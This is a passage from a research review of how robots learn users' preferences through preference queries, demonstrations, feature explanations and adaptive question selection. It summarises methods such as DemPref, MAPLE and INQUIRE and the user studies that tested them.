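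Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about the costs and rewards of each thing for the robot, and only two mostly copied what they had seen before. Those who reasoned about costs and rewards also made better predictions than most of the others. This supports the assumption that many viewers infer a reward function, at least when the instructions tell them that the robot is weighing costs.

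In these two studies, the robot had finished learning, but Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, studied people who were still teaching the robot. The 26 participants steered a simulated robot around a grid to show it how to reach a preferred goal, or a second goal if the first was too far away. After every five demonstrations, half of the participants watched five runs of what the robot had learned, with about the same proportion of successes and failures as in its overall behaviour. All participants made five predictions of each type early in the teaching and again at the end.

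| Average number correct out of 5 | Watched the robot's runs | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, early | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Next action, at the end | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Goal reached, early | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Goal reached, at the end | 4.8 | 3.9 |

All four differences were significant, though a data error removed six people from the goal predictions. Participants who watched the runs also taught more efficiently. All of them ended with a robot that could reach a goal from anywhere, while four of those who did not watch the runs gave up before that point. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot, so these ratings are a poor substitute for testing people's predictions.

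Some of this probably carries over to preference queries. Viewers who reason about costs can learn from a contrast between two motions, and a robot could start with easy contrasts before it shows surprising ones. But every demonstration Lee and colleagues chose showed what the robot would do, whereas in a preference query the robot might not choose either option itself. In that case, a user who mistakes one of them for a preview will predict the wrong behaviour. The policy also changes after each answer, so a correct prediction can soon be out of date.

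A simple remedy would be to play the robot's current best behaviour after each answer, clearly labelled, in a scene the user has not seen before. The results from Gu and colleagues make this promising, but their participants taught by demonstration. None of these studies tested whether people who answer preference queries can predict the robot's behaviour in new scenes. Gu and colleagues' participants also watched grid worlds in which the best action depended only on the current state, so the results do not show how well people would learn a policy that also depends on a hidden clock.

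### Preferences that form during the questions

The methods so far assume that users already know what they want and only the robot has to learn it. In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2012) point out that people often have to judge things they have never tried, and that what they expect to like can differ systematically from what they like.

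Hui and Boutilier studied a toolbar that suggests text styles in PowerPoint. Thirteen people compared versions of the toolbar from descriptions and screenshots. Eight others used both versions for ten short tasks each before choosing, so every question took twenty tasks. Some options were mixtures, such as a toolbar that gives excellent suggestions 70% of the time and useless ones otherwise. Hands-on use helped people understand these mixtures and appreciate what the suggestions were worth over a series of tasks. Similarly, a user can't tell from a single run how often a robot policy that involves chance will go wrong.

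A video of a robot arm shows the user more than a description would, but less than they would learn from being near the arm. They see how close it comes to a person's shoulder but don't feel it pass. Their answer may therefore still be a prediction of what they would prefer, and they could change their mind once the real arm moves beside them.

Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, turned the role of experience into a mathematical model. Their program controls the heating and cooling of a house while electricity prices vary. It asks questions such as how much money the user would need to save to accept an hour at one degree warmer. People can answer this more easily and accurately if they have recently felt similar conditions. In the model, the error in an answer has a typical size of

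fixed amount + c × (difference between the two situations + distance from the closest recent experience)

where c is a constant and an experience counts as more distant the longer ago it was. The effort of answering follows a similar formula, with an extra cost for situations so alike that the user can hardly tell them apart.

The temperatures the program sets now affect its questions, because they determine what the user can judge well. It may be worth making the house slightly cooler for an hour just to ask the user about that temperature. The program can also postpone questions about summer until summer comes.

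Perrault and Boutilier simulated users over 1,000 hours of real weather from Austin, Texas. The table compares three ways of asking. Net benefit is the user's total benefit minus the cost of answering.

| When the program asks | Questions | Net benefit | Net benefit if earlier hours count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 1,000 | $664 | $48 |
| Every hour for the first 200 hours | 200 | $861 | $55 |
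| Only if the answer seems worth its cost | 180 on average | $892 | $65 |
| Never, with the heating and cooling left off | 0 | $514 | $57 |

When earlier hours counted more, asking every question at the start was slightly worse than doing nothing. In a longer test that went from winter to summer and back, the selective program asked more questions when summer began, but not when winter returned, because it still had good information about winter.

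The simulated users answered more accurately with experience, but their preferences were fixed. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied users who had to discover their preferences by trying things. The robot saw which option the user asked for, but not how much the user enjoyed it.

Suppose someone's usual desk layout suits them on half of all days, and a new layout would suit them on 80%. They try the new one, and they always ask for whatever has worked best so far. If the first day with the new layout goes badly, they will go back to the old one and stay with it. This will happen to at least one in five people in this situation. Their requests for the old layout will look like a firm preference, so a robot that assumes they know what they like, and supplies whatever they request most often, will never bring the new one back.

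Chan and colleagues prove that if the user most often asks for the option with the best results so far, a robot can make the average loss per round shrink towards zero. It does this by following the most common request while also trying each option again from time to time, less and less often. They also computed a good strategy for a robot that knows the user is learning. The robot first lets the user experience the options, then watches what they ask for, and finally settles on the apparent favourite.

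This solution still assumes that the user has a fixed preference to discover, but the examples may also shape that preference. Suppose a user prefers a fast handover in the first question and a slow one after watching ten more examples. If the slow handover always suited them better and they needed to see it to know, the robot should discount the first answer. But if slow handovers began to look normal because most of the ten examples were slow, the later answer partly reflects the robot's choice of examples, and a different series of questions would have led to a different preference.

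One person's answers can't show whether the examples helped them discover a stable preference or shaped what they wanted. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to groups that see different series of examples, then letting everyone experience the full range. If the preferences were stable, the groups should end up with similar answers on average. A lasting difference would mean that the examples had shaped what people wanted. None of the studies described here included this test.

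The methods that make progress visible could make the problem worse. CMA-ES-IG concentrates on behaviour like the user's earlier favourites, and revealing questions don't vary what the robot treats as settled. If a user ranked the only fast handover last because it happened to look clumsy, later rounds would contain few fast handovers, so the user would have little chance to reconsider. The robot would then take the user's consistent choices among slow handovers as confirmation.

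Users' preferences sometimes change during a session. In the test where participants decided when to put the robot to work, one of the ten changed their preferences several times, and Habibian and colleagues could not say when that person's robot was ready. A robot could check for such changes by repeating an early question near the end, once the user has probably forgotten the first answer, and by occasionally including an option far from the current favourites. If the answers to the repeated question differ, the robot has a reason to keep asking, though it can't tell which answer to use.

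## What makes these questions easier to answer, and are they better than giving demonstrations?

How hard a question is depends partly on which trajectories the robot shows. People found pairs chosen by information gain easier than pairs chosen by volume removal, and they found CRED's sensible plans easier to compare than random motions. Researchers have also changed other parts of the interaction, by having the user demonstrate the task before any questions, letting them give a reason with each choice, or telling them what the robot is unsure about.

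### Starting from a demonstration

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined the two sources in a method called DemPref. The user first steers the robot through the task once or a few times. The program turns these demonstrations into a starting belief:

starting belief in w ∝ exp(β × total reward of the demonstrations under w)

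The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β sets how much weight the program gives the demonstrations. Suppose the user of the mug-carrying arm demonstrates a route with features (2, 1), which leaves more room around the person than around the laptop. With β at 1, the three candidate users start with probabilities of 0.40 for (1, 0), 0.15 for (0, 1) and 0.45 for (0.7, 0.7), instead of one third each. The program then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each answer.

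In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions taught the program the weights as well as 30 questions alone did in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing and 20 in a task where a Fetch arm reached for a goal. In the reaching task, however, three demonstrations gave a worse result than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce on the arm, so the extra ones made the program more confident in the wrong weights.

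One variant of the method protects against a poor demonstration by including it in the questions. The robot shows the demonstration beside two new trajectories, the user ranks all three, and the top-ranked one replaces the demonstration in the next question. When the starting demonstration was poor, the program learned as much from 10 of these questions as from about 20 ordinary ones in the landing task, and far more than from 25 ordinary ones in the driving task.

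*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, which extends DemPref, gives a version of the proof mentioned in the first section that demonstrations should come before the questions. It starts from the fact that a demonstration carries the same information whenever the user gives it, whereas the program can choose better questions after seeing one. The argument is sound for a single question, but for a series it also requires that questions chosen one at a time do at least as well as any other series, which the paper does not guarantee. In the paper's simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

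Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while keeping its arm low and away from a block. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers had chosen these amounts because they worked about equally well for a simulated user. Participants gave their demonstrations with a keyboard, and many struggled to control the arm.

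Participants significantly preferred DemPref when asked which robot did the task better and which system they would rather use again (p = 0.0201 for both), but they did not find it significantly easier to train the robot with it (p = 0.297). Several complained about the wait for each question, which was about 45 seconds, or more than 11 minutes in total. Choosing questions from a prepared list of trajectories, as the same group did in later work, avoids most of this delay.

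Some robots trained only on demonstrations never reached for the goal. They had learned to give so much weight to keeping clear of the block that they stayed away when it stood closer than in training. The two kinds of training worked about equally well for a simulated user, so the difference probably arose because people steered badly with the keyboard. Guiding the arm by hand might have narrowed the difference. The study compared demonstrations alone with a mixture of demonstrations and questions, so it can't show how well questions would work alone.

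### Asking for the reason

One of the 15 participants found it hard to work out what the questions were about. An earlier study had already made the topic explicit. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a second question, which asked what feature was most responsible for the user's preference. They model the answer as

P(feature) ∝ exp(β × weight of the feature × size of the difference in that feature)

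People are therefore most likely to name a feature that matters to them and that differs a lot between the two trajectories.

The second question can make a comparison useful when the choice alone would teach the robot almost nothing. The earlier choice between a roomy route, (1, 1), and a cramped one, (0, 0), had an expected information gain of only 0.004 bits. With β at 1, asking for the reason adds another 0.11 bits. If the user picks the roomy route and gives the person as the reason, the robot's beliefs move from one third each to 0.47 for (1, 0), 0.17 for (0, 1) and 0.35 for (0.7, 0.7).

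In driving simulations with seven features, the program learned faster with feature questions, whether or not the simulated users made mistakes. In a pilot study with a few real people, participants unexpectedly answered the comparisons more reliably when a feature question followed, with a rationality coefficient of 5.65 instead of 1.6. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, that raises the chance of picking the better one from 69% to 94%. Having to give a reason may make people look more carefully, or the comparisons may have been easier, because the program chose pairs that differed in fewer ways when it planned to ask about features.

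Letting simulated users answer "I don't know" to the feature question improved learning further. But the program learned much worse when it also took these answers into account in choosing its questions. Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal interacts badly with this more realistic model of the user.

Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type about how a car should drive. In new scenes, they preferred the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time. They rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness and 6.3 for helping them compare the trajectories. Each feature question required two answers, though, so the study doesn't show whether 20 of them are better than a longer series of plain comparisons taking the same time. The method also needs features that people can understand and name.

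Language models let users give reasons in their own words. In *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025), a language model turns the user's instructions and explanations into estimates of how much safety, scenery or speed matters, and comparisons refine these estimates. Users can also report that a question was too hard. The program ranks possible questions by how unpredictable their answers are, and the language model works down the list until it finds one it predicts the user can answer.

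The screening helps only if the language model is better than chance, so the share of hard questions it rejects and the share of answerable questions it accepts must add up to more than 100%. Mistral 7B, a small model, fell just short in both test tasks. In a route-planning task, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 62% of the hard questions and accepted 72% of the answerable ones, and the share of questions that users could answer rose from 43% to 58%. But the users were simulated, and a formula decided which questions were too hard for them. Mahmud and colleagues left studies with people to future work.

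### Naming what the robot is unsure about

A robot can often detect from demonstrations what the user neglected. In the coffee-cup example from the first section, the cup's angle stays nearly constant from one demonstration to the next while the distance from the laptop varies. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues turn this observation into a method:

1. The program calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
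2. A language model reads a description of the task and removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance from an apple.
3. For each remaining feature, the program compares the variation with two reference distributions. One comes from simulated demonstrators who attend to the feature, and the other from simulated demonstrators who ignore it.
4. It picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variation.
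5. The robot names those features and asks the user for more demonstrations that focus on them.

The program then assumes that the first demonstrations carry little information about the neglected features, and that the new ones carry little about anything else.

Twelve people tested the last step on a real Franka arm. They gave extra demonstrations after a plain request, after watching a run of what the robot had learned, or after hearing which feature it was unsure about. Demonstrations given after hearing about the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test trajectories. Those given in the other two conditions made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. People who watched a run often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn, so showing its current behaviour may not be enough to reveal a specific gap.

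The benefit depended on how the program used the demonstrations. When the program didn't assume which features each set gave information about, the demonstrations given after an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it made that assumption in every condition, the conditions no longer differed significantly. But the program has a good reason to assume what the person was focusing on only after an explanation.

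The explanation was ambiguous. When participants heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching a run, and two preferred the plain request.

Asking for more demonstrations also means relying again on the person who struggled with the first ones. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead use the same diagnosis to improve preference queries. Ordinarily, the robot starts from the belief it formed from the demonstrations. If the user neglected the distance from the person, that belief may be confidently wrong, and the robot needs the first few questions to correct it. The researchers therefore replace it with an "informed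 prior", which treats each feature according to the diagnosis. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers, where ± gives the standard deviation.

| Feature | Diagnosis | Weight estimated from the demonstrations | Weight in the informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | Well demonstrated | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| Distance from the person | Neglected | 0.1 ± 0.1 | No estimate, all values equally likely |
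| Distance from the apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.11 |

The program asks a language model ten times whether each feature is relevant. Nine of the ten replies for the apple were "irrelevant", so the prior holds the apple's weight near zero, a little less tightly than if all ten had agreed. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the weight on distance from the person. Information gain is therefore higher for pairs that differ in that distance, without any change to the formula.

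The interface can also name the neglected feature and prompt the user to focus on it when comparing the trajectories. The program then treats the answer as a judgement of that feature alone.

In simulation, the researchers tried 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The informed prior gave a reward 13.0% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the simulated demonstrator had ignored both the distance from a person and the direction a utensil pointed. If the program mistakes a well-demonstrated feature for a neglected one, however, it discards good evidence.

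Explanations had mixed effects on the simulated users, who ignored every feature that the explanation didn't name. When one feature was neglected, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. For example, the answers showed that distance from the person mattered, but not how to balance it against distance from the laptop.

### What the explanations did for people

Twelve people then took part in a study that varied the prior (ordinary or informed) and whether the questions came with an explanation. Each person did two tasks under each of the four combinations and answered ten questions per task, for a total of 80.

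Both the informed prior and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each helped about equally on its own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). With explanations, participants also found the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and better understood what the robot was trying to learn from each one (p = 0.026). The table gives their workload and final rankings.

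| Version | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 = favourite) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prior | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Ordinary prior with explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed prior with explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations helped the robot learn and significantly reduced perceived workload (p = 0.002). The informed prior also helped the robot learn, by improving the choice of questions, but made no difference to perceived workload.

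Contrary to expectations, participants with explanations were also not significantly more likely to feel that the questions covered what mattered in the task (p = 0.113), and their rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.231). Some participants liked being told where to look, while others wanted to balance the features themselves, and one was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest that later questions should gradually invite the user to consider more features, but they have not tested this.

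The study probably overstates how much the explanations help. The researchers had told participants to keep the mug away from the laptop, so participants who were then asked to focus on the distance to the laptop could pick whichever motion stayed further away. A user at home would have to decide how much distance is enough and what to give up for it. The program also received a correct diagnosis of the flawed demonstrations, which came from a simulated user. The study therefore tests how well questions fill a known gap, not how reliably a robot would find the gaps in a real person's teaching.

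As the first section described, these participants reported much less physical demand than the twelve who had given demonstrations after an explanation in the earlier study. Excluding physical demand, the average workloads were close, at 20.1 for questions and 22.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.658). This comparison includes only questions with explanations. Without explanations, the average workload was about 25 for questions, no lower than the 24.2 for demonstrations. Questions clearly spare people the effort of moving the arm, but there is little evidence that they require less thought.

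### Letting the program choose the kind of question

A robot can vary the kind of teaching it asks for as it learns. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) lets the program choose among four options before each interaction: a demonstration; a preference query; a correction, in which the user improves a trajectory the robot has shown; and a yes-or-no rating of a single trajectory.

To compare them, the program treats every response as accepting some trajectories and rejecting others. A demonstration accepts one trajectory and rejects every other one the user could have shown. In a preference query, the user rejects only the other trajectory on display. The probability of a response is

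P(response) = sum of exp(β × reward) over the accepted trajectories / the same sum over all accepted and rejected trajectories

The program can then calculate the information gain of each option and divide it by the logarithm of a score for the burden it places on the user. Fitzgerald and colleagues set this score at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference query and 5 for a rating. The table applies these scores to invented information gains for early and late in a session.

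| Kind of question | Cost | Early gain (bits) | Early score | Late gain (bits) | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Correction | 15 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Preference query | 10 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Yes-or-no rating | 5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

The program would ask for a demonstration early on and a rating later. A demonstration's cost is four times that of a rating, but because the program uses the logarithm of the cost, it divides the demonstration's gain by a number only 1.9 times as large. To get the most information per minute of the user's time, a designer would divide by the cost itself, and the program would then choose the rating even at the start.

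With all costs equal, the program chose one demonstration and then switched to preference queries in three of the four simulated tasks, though it occasionally chose another demonstration in the spacecraft landing. Palan and colleagues had fixed a similar sequence in advance. In the fourth task, where demonstrations were unavailable, the program began with 14 to 18 corrections before switching to preference queries. With the unequal costs, it used more ratings.

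On average across the tasks, INQUIRE learned better than DemPref with three demonstrations and better than methods that asked only one kind of question. Its advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation. A second demonstration from the same starting point is likely to repeat the first, so always asking for three wastes the user's effort.

The simulated teacher always gave the best response it could find, which makes demonstrations look more useful than they would be from a person using a keyboard. The program also treated every kind of response as equally reliable, but a user's clumsy demonstration may still be roughly right, while a mistaken "no" conveys the opposite of what the user meant. Fitzgerald and colleagues propose a separate reliability setting for each kind of response. They have not tested the method with people, and the costs were only examples,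 so it is unknown whether the program's choices would suit a real user.

### Reading the user studies

Researchers often assign participants a goal, as Palan and colleagues and both studies by Merker and colleagues did. This gives them a true reward to compare the result with, but the comparison measures how well people convey an instruction. People with their own wishes may be undecided or change their minds as they watch. Assigned goals can also leave room for disagreement. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues gave participants four aims and scored the results as if all four mattered equally. Someone who cared more about the person than the laptop would have scored lower for teaching that preference accurately. Basu and colleagues let people use their own driving preferences, so they had no true reward to compare with and relied on which result people chose.

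The studies are also small, with 10 to 15 participants each. Every participant tried all the versions being compared, which removes much of the variation between people, so a large effect can be visible even in a small group. A result that isn't significant is much harder to interpret. For example, the explanations in *Asking Smarter Questions* had the two best average ranks, and a larger study might have confirmed a preference for them. Many participants were also students or had worked with robots before, so the results may not hold for older people or people wary of a moving robot arm.

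A method can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Many simulations report the alignment between the true and learned weights, but *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out that the wrong weights can still lead to the best behaviour. Another measure, which Basu and colleagues call regret, is how much true reward the user loses when the robot acts on the learned weights. The table shows both measures for the earlier kitchen with only two routes, whose features are (3, 1) and (1, 2).

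| True weights | Learned weights | Alignment | Route chosen | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.71 | (3, 1), the best | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | (0.4, 0.92) | 0.99 | (1, 2), not the best | 0.13 |

The robot with the less accurate weights behaves perfectly here, while the one with nearly perfect weights takes the wrong route and loses a little reward. The order could reverse in a kitchen with other routes. Alignment is therefore more relevant if the robot will use its weights in many new situations, and lost reward if the designer knows where the robot will work.

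Neither measure is available for a real user, because nobody knows the user's true weights. A program can still check how well it predicts answers it hasn't seen, but it may predict well even if its weights are wrong. In a route-planning task, Mahmud and colleagues found that a method that learned only from comparisons came close to MAPLE's accuracy after many answers, but its weights still pointed in a noticeably different direction. They suggest the method had fitted the examples too closely and might fail on unfamiliar routes.

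The results for CMA-ES-IG suggest that users may be more satisfied with a method that has learned slightly less if they see the examples improve over time.

Workload studies usually rely on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Averaging the six ratings can hide a large difference in one of them, as it did with physical demand. People also fill it in after a fixed number of questions or demonstrations, so it doesn't measure the total work needed to get a robot that behaves acceptably. Questions that are easier than demonstrations could still take more work overall if many more of them are needed.

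A fairer comparison would have the same people teach the same robot their own preferences with each method, and record how long they took to be satisfied. It would also test the robot in new scenes, in case people stopped too early. None of the studies described here compared questions alone with demonstrations alone in this way. The evidence is stronger for using both, with a demonstration to give the robot a rough idea and questions to correct what the demonstration got wrong or left out.
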